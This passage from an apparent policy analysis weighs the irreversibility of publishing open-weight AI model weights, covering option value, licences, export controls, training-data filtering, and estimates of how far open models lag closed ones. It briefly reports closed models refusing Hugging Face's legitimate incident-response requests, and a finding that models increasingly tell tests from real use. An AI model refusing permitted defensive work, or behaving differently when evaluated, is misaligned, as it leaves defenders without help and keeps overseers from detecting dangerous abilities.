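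Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem among firms that adopt AI. Firms bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they can adopt the technology too quickly and in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform might profit from disinformation that badly damaged democracy. In their model, taxes set separately for each industry could correct the pace and order of adoption. If a government can't set separate taxes, they suggest that banning the technology from the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen may help.

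A developer's interests can also make it withhold too much. It can charge for hosted access but may earn nothing from people who download the weights for free, so it might never publish them, even after researchers had shown the model to be safe. The clinic would then never get the benefit of running the model itself, and the developer would have no reason to consider that loss.

### Precaution and its limits

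Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turns the economists' result into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, which means accepting some cost now. For the developer in the example, that cost is 10 if it simply waits, the benefit it forgoes in period 1, but only 2 if it offers hosted access.

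Four years earlier, Sunstein (2002) had criticized a broader kind of precaution in *The Paralyzing Principle*. The strong precautionary principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein objected that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Long trials for new medicines protect patients from bad drugs but also deprive them of good ones. If a government bans nuclear power, people may burn more coal. The cost of regulation may also lead to deaths, because it can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. By one disputed estimate, spending $200 million on regulation could cause as many as 30 deaths.

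The objection also applies to AI, where a rule against risking irreversible harm can forbid both releasing a model and withholding it. If a developer withholds a model that would have sped up the search for a treatment, some patients may die before the treatment arrives. If the developer releases the model, an attacker may use it to shut down a hospital, and other patients may die.

Sunstein thinks precaution seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, and they fear new technologies more than familiar dangers. If a published model harmed a patient, that patient might be easy to identify, but nobody would know which patients a withheld model could have saved. Defenders of precaution can answer that officials tend to neglect distant dangers and need a push to address them. Sunstein accepts that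 this is sometimes true, but points out that officials may also neglect the people precaution would harm, such as those who would benefit from cheaper food if governments allowed genetically modified crops.

The best reply to the paralysis objection is to assign a value to both irreversible losses. The OECD chapter recommends this for climate policy, where acting and delaying both cause irreversible losses, and the developer can do the same. Suppose some patients would die because of the wait, a permanent loss of 5 on top of the benefits forgone in period 1. Waiting would then be worth 8 − 5 = 3, less than the 4 from publishing now. The quasi-option value would still be 8, because waiting would cause the loss of 5 whether or not the developer used what it learned. So a large quasi-option value is a reason to wait, but other losses can outweigh it. If hosted access could reach those patients,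 it would prevent the loss and remain the best choice.

Regulators often can't estimate the probability of either loss. The OECD chapter argues that waiting may still help, because people may learn the probabilities in the meantime. This is a much stronger argument for a delay with a research plan than for an open-ended one.

### Models of AI release and adoption

Economists have recently applied this reasoning to companies that use or sell AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) considers a firm that can deploy an AI system fully, run a small pilot or wait. The firm can't recover the cost of deployment, and the installed system benefits from only part of any later progress in AI. A pilot earns nothing at first, but the firm learns from it how to use AI. In one illustration, later progress improves the installed system by only a fifth as much as the best available AI. The pilot is then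 worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If the installed system improved by four fifths as much, full deployment would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice.

Faster progress can be a reason to delay full deployment, because a firm that commits today may be left with an outdated system. Greater uncertainty makes both running a pilot and waiting more valuable. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, says his numbers are illustrative, not estimates. He also counts only the adopting firm's profit. If a tax office used his method to decide whether to replace its caseworkers, it would count the cost of installing the system but not the fact that taxpayers could no longer talk to a person.

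Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, tries to explain why AI companies release products in bursts. In his model, a company can make a cheap, reversible "patch", such as a price change, or an expensive "pivot" to a new underlying model, which is harder to undo. The company also controls how often it publishes results about performance and safety. In the model, it does best by announcing short periods, at certain points, when it will publish no results. Buhai predicts that companies will publish fewer results just before a major release, which could be tested against their release notes and evaluation reports.

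His model includes the company, its lenders and a buyer who decides when to adopt the product. Irreversibility matters mainly because of the cost of changing course if lenders took over the company. The model includes no harm to anyone outside these transactions. The silence does no damage in the model because everyone can see that it is deliberate, but in practice it would come just when outsiders most needed information to object to a release.

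Commey includes more people, counting benefits to users, harm from skilled attackers and opportunists, and a one-off loss for effects that nobody can reverse. He compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with few restrictions. He assumes that irreversible losses can also occur under controlled access, for instance if the provider's systems fail or a government captures them. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 25.8% of combinations where its own irreversible losses were low and 12.7% where they were high.

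Commey stresses that these percentages are not probabilities, and they change considerably with the range of assumptions. They also depend on how soon attackers and defenders could get a similar model elsewhere. The main limitation for estimating the value of waiting is that the laboratory commits to its plan at the start. Defenders can use the delay to prepare, but the laboratory can't cancel publication if it discovers something alarming, so Commey's analysis includes a penalty for irreversibility but omits quasi-option value. In the two-period example, a developer that promised to publish in period 2 whatever the researchers found would expect to lose 6.

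*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also favours giving defenders a model before the public, and finds this the best choice across the range of costs it examines. Its inputs come from a panel of language models, and it measures how much better off defenders are than they would be after an immediate public release. That measure largely leaves out the clinic and speakers of a neglected language who want to adapt the model.

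These calculations give almost no weight to people not yet born. Commey's baseline uses a discount rate of 0.35 a year, so a loss ten years from now counts for about 3% of the same loss today. He presents the rate as an illustration. It may suit a company that expects its model to be obsolete within two years, but it is a poor way to value an option somebody might want in 2060.

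## Publishing a model's weights

The two-period example treated publication as permanent, and in practice it is, because every download is a complete, working copy and nobody keeps a list of who has one.

Suppose a developer uploads a model to Hugging Face. Each person who downloads it can run it without contacting the developer or the site again. Some upload it elsewhere, and these copies stay up if the original page disappears. Others train it further on their own data and publish the result under a new name. A site that searched only for exact copies would miss any version whose weights had changed even slightly. Many more people run the model privately, where nobody else can see what they do with it.

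*On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft published a model called WizardLM 2 on Hugging Face in April 2024 and promptly deleted it because the company had not tested it for toxic output. People had already downloaded the model and shared it again.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with the larger gpt-oss model, which OpenAI could not have taken back. When the paper was written, that model had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. The number of people with a copy is probably much smaller, since one organisation's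 servers may download the same file many times, but OpenAI has no way to find out.

Publication also makes faults harder to correct. A developer can fix a bug in a hosted model for everyone at once, but a fix to a published model reaches only those who install it, and the bug may already be in hundreds of products built on the model. People can also remove the safeguards from published weights. Developers can embed identifying signals that help them trace altered versions, but they cannot delete the copies they find, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, these signals are harder to sustain in open weights than behind an API.

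### Changing the licence

A developer that regrets a release can take down the official files, publish a corrected version and set stricter terms for later models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than Kimi K2. Alibaba published a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion weights under the permissive Apache licence, but restricted commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion. These steps don't affect the copies of earlier models that people already have. Anyone who downloaded a model under an ordinary open-source licence can keep using it and passing it on, because these licences are irrevocable.

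Gagnon and colleagues want to change that with "Modifiable" licences, under which a developer could require everyone to move to a newer version, forbid particular uses or withdraw permission altogether. The developer would have to treat all users alike, act in good faith to prevent harm or legal liability, and give people time to comply. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too. In their example, a developer publishes a model that analyses body movement to prevent accidents at work, then learns that people are using it to identify individuals by their gait for mass surveillance. The developer bans that use and gives everyone 30 days to stop.

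Such a licence would create a legal duty to stop using the model, but it couldn't force anyone to stop. It would work best on hospitals, banks and software companies, which check their licences and don't want to be sued. An extortionist would ignore it, and *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's terms prohibited it. Gagnon and colleagues themselves think licence files alone are unlikely to carry the change to every downstream user. The legal duty may also be weak, because open-source licences traditionally rely on copyright, and @IT reports that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights.

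A revocable licence would also disadvantage honest users, because the clinic would again depend on the developer's permission. If the developer revoked the licence, the clinic would probably comply and the extortionist would not, so revocation would mostly remove the option of using the model from people who had been using it well.

### Recall orders and export controls

Governments have more power than licensors, but they also have to deal with copies that have already been distributed. The EU's AI Act borrows the ideas of withdrawal and recall from product safety law. Withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to withdraw or recall it.

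These ideas suit published weights less well than they suit a faulty toaster, which its owner can return, or a hosted model, which its provider can disable. A provider could remove its official files, and regulators could pressure hosting sites and companies that sell access to the model in Europe, since they know who those companies are. These steps might greatly reduce ordinary use, but they would not remove copies on people's own computers. The Act defines both terms as measures "aiming" at a result, so a provider might satisfy a recall order by making a serious attempt, even if thousands of copies remained.

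Export controls are effective when a company still controls access to its model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Such an order could not switch off a model whose weights were public. Khawam (2026) recounts the episode in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and argues that controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

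Governments can act before a model's weights are published, and China may soon do so. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of certain large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any of three criteria: 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, two trillion weights, or a place in the global top ten. By ChinaTalk's account, no released Chinese model has met the first criterion and only four have met the second. The third is much vaguer, because the draft names no ranking body and allows rankings by performance, safety, usage and other measures.

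The draft sensibly exempts weights that are already public, since nobody could enforce a ban on exporting them. But as ChinaTalk points out, the exemption gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. A rule meant to make developers pause before an irreversible step could therefore lead them to take it sooner.

The rules may also turn out to be mild. The Chinese government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports of open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The restrictions would not cover ordinary access through websites and APIs, and the public can comment on the draft until 15 November, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), by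 the Washington think tank CNAS, nonetheless describes a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. CNAS had earlier pointed to a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had discussed curbs on overseas access, including a bar on public release, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

If foreign developers lose access to new open-weight models, they will still have the ones they have already downloaded. Publishing a model's weights protects people who build on it from losing that model, but it doesn't guarantee them a successor.

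Governments can also control the computer chips needed to train new models. This may affect who can produce the next dangerous model, but it does nothing about weights that are already public.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Since a developer can do little after publication, it has to do most of its safety work beforehand. One approach is to filter the training data. A model normally learns from an enormous collection of text that includes some dangerous material, and safeguards added later teach it not to use what it learned. Filtering removes the dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it.

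Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then trained the filtered models on such text, as an attacker might, using up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

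The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien. But it removed many harmless documents, which is hard to avoid when dangerous ones are rare. If 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly removes 2% of the others will discard 950 dangerous documents and 19,980 harmless ones. About 95% of what it discards is therefore harmless, and 50 dangerous documents remain in the collection.

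Later results have been mixed. Other researchers have also used filtering to reduce what models know about dangerous biology, but Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective on gpt-oss. The reasons for the difference are hard to identify because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness. It may not work well for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It is also unknown whether larger models, which can learn more from less data, would need much stricter filters. A developer might not find out that its filter had failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

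A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. If a vaccine researcher supplies the missing papers, the model can help with them, but it can also help an attacker who has the same papers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends combining filtering with other defences. But unlike monitoring and usage limits, filtering keeps working after the developer has lost control of the weights.

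### Who gains options and who loses them

Publication opens some options and closes others, and most of these changes help one group at another's expense.

| Option | Opened or closed | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying how the model works inside | Opened | Universities, auditors, rival developers | The developer, which gives up some secrets |
| Adapting the model | Opened | Speakers of neglected languages, specialist firms, criminals | Victims of harmful versions |
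| Running it on one's own computers | Opened | The clinic, people with poor internet connections | The developer, which may lose paying customers |
| Independence from a single supplier | Opened | Governments, small companies | Companies that sell access to closed models |
| Monitoring how people use the model | Closed | Anyone who wants privacy, including criminals | The developer, investigators |
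| Correcting a fault for everyone at once | Closed | Users who need a version that never changes | Users who don't install the correction |
| Withholding a capability from attackers | Closed | Attackers, and defenders who had no access before | Possible victims |

There is good evidence that researchers use the first of these options. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights. Hosted access would not have been enough for this work, though a private loan of the weights might have been for some of it.

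Governments also use open weights. An index of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China includes 40 language-model projects that disclose how they were built. One of the index's creators explains in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that 19 of these started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both. So more than half relied at least partly on weights that somebody else had published.

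It is uncertain how independent open weights make a government. It can run the model without the developer's permission, but it still needs chips, data centres and people who can maintain the system, and it might come to depend on this surrounding technology. An essay in Lawfare compares China's open-weight models with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to developing countries. Ethiopia could no longer do without its network, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining position.

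Closed models can fail people who are defending against an attack. When Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it asked closed frontier models for help with its response, but their built-in restrictions blocked the requests. The company instead used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, as @IT reports. Such requests are hard for a safeguard to judge because someone investigating an attack may ask much the same questions as someone planning one.

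Hugging Face had a useful option during an emergency because another company had published a model's weights. But this is only one case, and developers of closed models could instead have given security teams less restricted versions, if they had checked who the teams were before the attack began. The attack also shows that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, since an unreleased OpenAI model broke in.

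### The dispute of July 2026

That same month, a public dispute over open weights began after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.

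On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reported 77 signatories at first, and @IT reported 235 by the end of the weekend. Google and OpenAI joined late. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign.

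*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) accepts that publication is irreversible, since released weights are beyond the developer's control and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But its signatories argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also be breached, be misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few such models, a single failure can do more damage. Open weights, they argue, let many people look for faults and let customers leave a supplier without losing what they have built.

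Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

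Amodei disagreed with the signatories about defence. They think wide access helps defenders, while he thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

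Both sides therefore oppose a general ban, and both accept that nobody can recall published weights. They differ over what to assume before there is good evidence. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a reasonable rule for a hosted model, whose developer can respond once somebody demonstrates a harm, but for a published model the demonstration may come too late to prevent the harm. Amodei's proposal deals with this problem, but it depends on tests that can detect the danger. He acknowledged that testing would also have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part.

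Both sides also have money at stake. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips in more places if many small companies build AI, and that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

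### The asymmetry argument

The most common argument for holding weights back starts from the fact that publication works in only one direction. In full, it has four premises:

1. A developer that withholds a model can publish it later.
2. A developer that publishes a model cannot withdraw it.
3. During the wait, people will learn something that bears on the decision.
4. Waiting costs less than this learning is worth.

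If all four are true, the developer should wait, but each premise is open to objections.

A developer can publish a withheld model's weights later, but it may never do so. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. @IT reports that RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally been growing, and that commercial reasons have been replacing safety reviews as the cause.

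Some developers publish a model's weights after a delay. Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then offered wider access and an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The Manhattan Institute wants to make such delays more predictable. American laboratories are seeking an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The institute proposes that, in return, they commit to publishing capable models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

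**Withdrawing a published model.** Hardly anyone disputes that a published model cannot be withdrawn, but critics can argue that this matters less than it appears to. Someone may steal a closed model's weights, and those copies could also spread permanently. Publication therefore makes spread certain, when there was already a smaller chance of it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also predicts that misuse of the largest models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because these models are expensive and difficult to run or retrain. This is only partly reassuring, since such groups may also be able to do the most harm, and a skilled team can share an altered version with people who could not have made it.

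What developers learn by delaying a release depends on how well they test the model in the meantime. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. If developers tested no better than that during a delay, they would learn little, and the delay would still have drawbacks.

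Better testing would help, but private tests have limits. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. Outsiders might find faults that the developer overlooked, and some of their methods require the weights. The developer could allow much of this research without irreversibly publishing the weights by lending them to a few trusted groups, but these groups would still miss any faults that only a much larger number of people would have found.

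**The downside of waiting.** This premise is the hardest to establish, because the downsides and benefits of waiting fall on different people. Even if the developer offers hosted access, people like the clinic's patients are still worse off if it waits to publish the weights. Waiting may also achieve less if another developer will soon publish something similar. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes a UK government analysis that found the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

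A more serious objection is that withholding weights can entrench a few firms. While developers wait, customers build their work around closed models, and the companies selling access use the revenue to extend their lead. By the time researchers have shown that a model is safe to publish, nobody else may be able to compete. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules that penalise open weights would favour closed systems and leave other countries to lead in open ones. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

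If entrenchment is hard to reverse, the argument has left out an irreversible loss that waiting could cause. There is some evidence that it can be reversed. Among companies using OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, Chinese models' share of the text processed rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to figures that @IT cites. But OpenRouter is designed for switching between models, so its customers are probably much readier to switch than most. They also had these alternatives only because several Chinese developers had kept publishing their weights. If every developer had waited, closed suppliers would have faced much less competition.

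The argument is therefore strongest for briefly delaying a model that goes well beyond anything already public, and weak for an ordinary model well behind the frontier, where there is less danger to discover. It is also easy to abuse. There is always more to learn, so a developer could use the same four premises every year to justify another year's delay. To guard against this, the developer can announce at the start which tests it will run, when it will decide, and what results would lead it to publish.

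## When others will soon have the same capability

If one developer withholds a model and another publishes an equally capable one three months later, the first has delayed general access to the capability by three months. That may be worth doing, but it is worth much less than a ten-year delay. A developer judging a release therefore needs to compare it with what rivals, thieves and cheaper computers would have made possible anyway.

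A release can change that course of events in three ways. It can bring a capability forward, so that people have it in January instead of June. It can widen access to people such as a lone extortionist, who would not have had an equal model by June even if a foreign intelligence agency had built or stolen one. It can also make the capability permanently available when it might otherwise have stayed rare, for instance if the rival model that appears in June is only hosted, or if the agency keeps the weights it stole to itself.

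The same comparison applies to benefits. If the clinic could download an equal model in June, a release in January would give it five extra months of use. Speakers of a neglected language might gain much more if the only alternative were a hosted model they could not train further.

### How a capability spreads

Other developers can train a similar model using published methods and their own computers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, along with six smaller versions. As Commey notes, access to capable reasoning models then no longer depended on any single American laboratory's release decisions.

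Distillation can be quicker, because a developer that trains on another model's outputs can skip some of the work of learning how to produce them. It requires only the outputs, so a hosted model can help others catch up even if nobody steals its weights. Distillation may transfer some capabilities better than others. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation. Closed models often refuse to write attack code, so their outputs may contain few examples to train on.

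Theft gives the exact model to the thief but usually to nobody else. Attackers can also use a hosted model without having its weights by buying access through an intermediary.

Falling costs spread a capability from a few organisations to many. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so few people could use the weights when it published them. But smaller models tend to catch up. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that models that fit on a consumer graphics card have matched the performance of the best models within a year.

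An attacker needs only one of these routes to work. Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance of succeeding and that the routes are independent, so their rates add up. Suppose the average wait is two years for an open-weight release of equal capability, and four years each for a successful theft and a successful distillation. The rates are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 a year, which add up to 1, so the average wait for whichever comes first is one year. If the developer made theft impossible, the wait would rise only to 16 months.

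### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in a downloadable one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated it using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

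"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. When they required its main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. On average the best open model was 8 points behind on the index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so the four-month estimate may be low. Epoch AI says it may also be low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and because the leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

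The range of four to seven months mentioned earlier comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and applies only to hacking. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The institute also tested models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

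The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute treats the comparison based on them as weaker evidence because there were only a few. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared.

More recent results do not suggest that the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing quickly. Epoch AI reported on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind closed models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on data from outside the institute, gave a range of four to eight months. About half a year is therefore a reasonable working estimate.

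All of these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. Open developers may take a different amount of time to match today's best closed model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. If open-weight models kept to their old trend, they would take about seven months longer than usual to match it.

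### The two-period example with a rival

In the earlier two-period example, publishing immediately was worth 4, waiting for the researchers' findings was worth 8, and offering hosted access while waiting was worth 16. In that example, nobody else could publish an equal model. Now let q be the probability that somebody else publishes one in period 2, regardless of what the first developer decides or its researchers find.

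It makes no difference who publishes the model if it is safe. If it is dangerous, the rival's release produces a benefit of 10 and a harm of 80, a net loss of 70 that waiting was meant to prevent. The model is dangerous with probability 0.2, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 70 × q = 14q. Publishing now is still worth 4, because a second copy of the same capability adds no benefit or harm.

| What the developer does | Value | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
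|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes now | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits, then publishes only if the model is safe | 8 − 14q | 8 | 1 | −6 |
| Offers hosted access, then publishes only if the model is safe | 16 − 14q | 16 | 9 | 2 |

Waiting beats publishing only while q is below 2/7 (about 29%). Hosted access stays ahead until q reaches 6/7 (about 86%), because it provides most of the early benefit whatever the rival does. The quasi-option value of waiting falls from 8 to 8 − 8q, because the findings are useful only if they arrive while the developer still has a decision to make.

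The open-weight lag gives a rough idea of q. If a rival is equally likely to publish in any month and the average wait is six months, q passes 2/7 after about two months and 6/7 after nearly twelve. With the other numbers unchanged, a developer without hosted access should therefore wait for a six-week study but not a six-month one, while a developer with hosted access could wait for either.

The example also assumes that a dangerous model does no harm until period 2, so it leaves out the extra harm from publishing earlier. Suppose that publishing a dangerous model now also causes a harm of 20 in period 1. Publishing now is then worth 4 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. Waiting is better than publishing now if q is below 4/7, and hosted access is better than publishing now even if a rival is certain to publish.

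The developer may be able to influence q. Hosting a model could raise q by making distillation easier, though hosting would still beat plain waiting unless it raised q by more than 4/7. Sharing the researchers' findings could reduce the damage. If half of rivals would hold back after a warning that the model was dangerous, waiting would be worth 8 − 7q and would beat publishing as long as q was below 4/7. So even a developer that cannot stop rivals from publishing has a reason to investigate, provided it shares its findings with them.

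### Who is delayed by waiting

Commey's model gives skilled attackers and ordinary defenders different chances of finding a substitute for a withheld model, whereas using a single q means assuming that everyone gets the rival model on the same day. In his illustrative baseline, skilled attackers take just over a year on average to find one, and defenders take about 17 months.

If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). After one year, that chance is 39% for skilled attackers (λ = 0.95), 50% for defenders (λ = 0.70), and close to 100% for opportunists, who have hardly any other way to get the capability. A release adds to what a group can do only if the group would otherwise still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to everyone, publishing it therefore adds most to what opportunists can do, less for defenders,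 and least for skilled attackers. The argument that attackers will get the capability anyway may therefore apply to a government's hackers but not to a teenager with a grudge.

The comparison reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, a release adds nearly four times as much to the attackers' expected capability after a year as to the defenders'.

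Such comparisons don't settle which policy is best, because misuse and permanent losses also matter. In a simplified version of Commey's model, publication overtakes controlled access at most once as skilled attackers find substitutes faster. It never does if opportunistic misuse or the permanent loss is large enough.

Suppose a hostile state already has an equally capable model. Withholding the model no longer slows that state down, but it may still deprive defenders of its use. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, publishing with safeguards is then better if the yearly benefit, after subtracting the harm from opportunistic misuse, is more than 35% of the one-off permanent loss.

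Controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of cases when Commey allowed a narrow range of assumptions. With a wide range, that rose to 32.3%, almost tied with publication with safeguards. Within his main range, controlled access was best in 2.5% of the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of the quarter with the most. He acknowledges that nobody has measured how quickly attackers or defenders find substitutes.

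His assumption that the two groups find substitutes independently is also a problem. Another developer's open-weight release, perhaps the most likely source of a substitute, would reach both groups at once. Their waits would then differ mainly because of theft, distillation and how quickly each could start using the published model.

### A head start for defenders

In Commey's baseline, giving selected defenders a 1.72-year head start is slightly better than publishing immediately with safeguards. He warns against treating that figure as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed.

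*The Oracle's Gambit* models a race over software flaws, played in one-week rounds, that shows why a head start could help. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Because the defender has more to do, giving both sides a better model barely helps the defender. When both sides used Mythos Preview instead of GPT-4o, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's score improved only from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's score improved to −9.47.

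The best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and typically 12 weeks with one. When the researchers varied the capability estimates, a head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on the pair of models. But the best length also depends on how much is lost by delaying the release, a value the researchers chose themselves because they could not get it from public data.

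The most important assumption is that the attacker keeps using the older model until the laboratory publishes the new one. Twenty-four weeks is about five and a half months, which is roughly the measured open-weight lag. Another developer might therefore publish an equal model before the head start ends. Someone might also steal the weights.

Commey's model allows for this. Let μ be the yearly rate at which selected defenders get protection working, λ the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. The probability that protection comes before both the substitute and the public release is

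μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With his baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95, a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time. If the defenders' rate is 0.5 and the attackers' is 4, a full year succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it further hardly helps. A long head start therefore does little for slow defenders unless attackers are slow too.

### Small risks that add up

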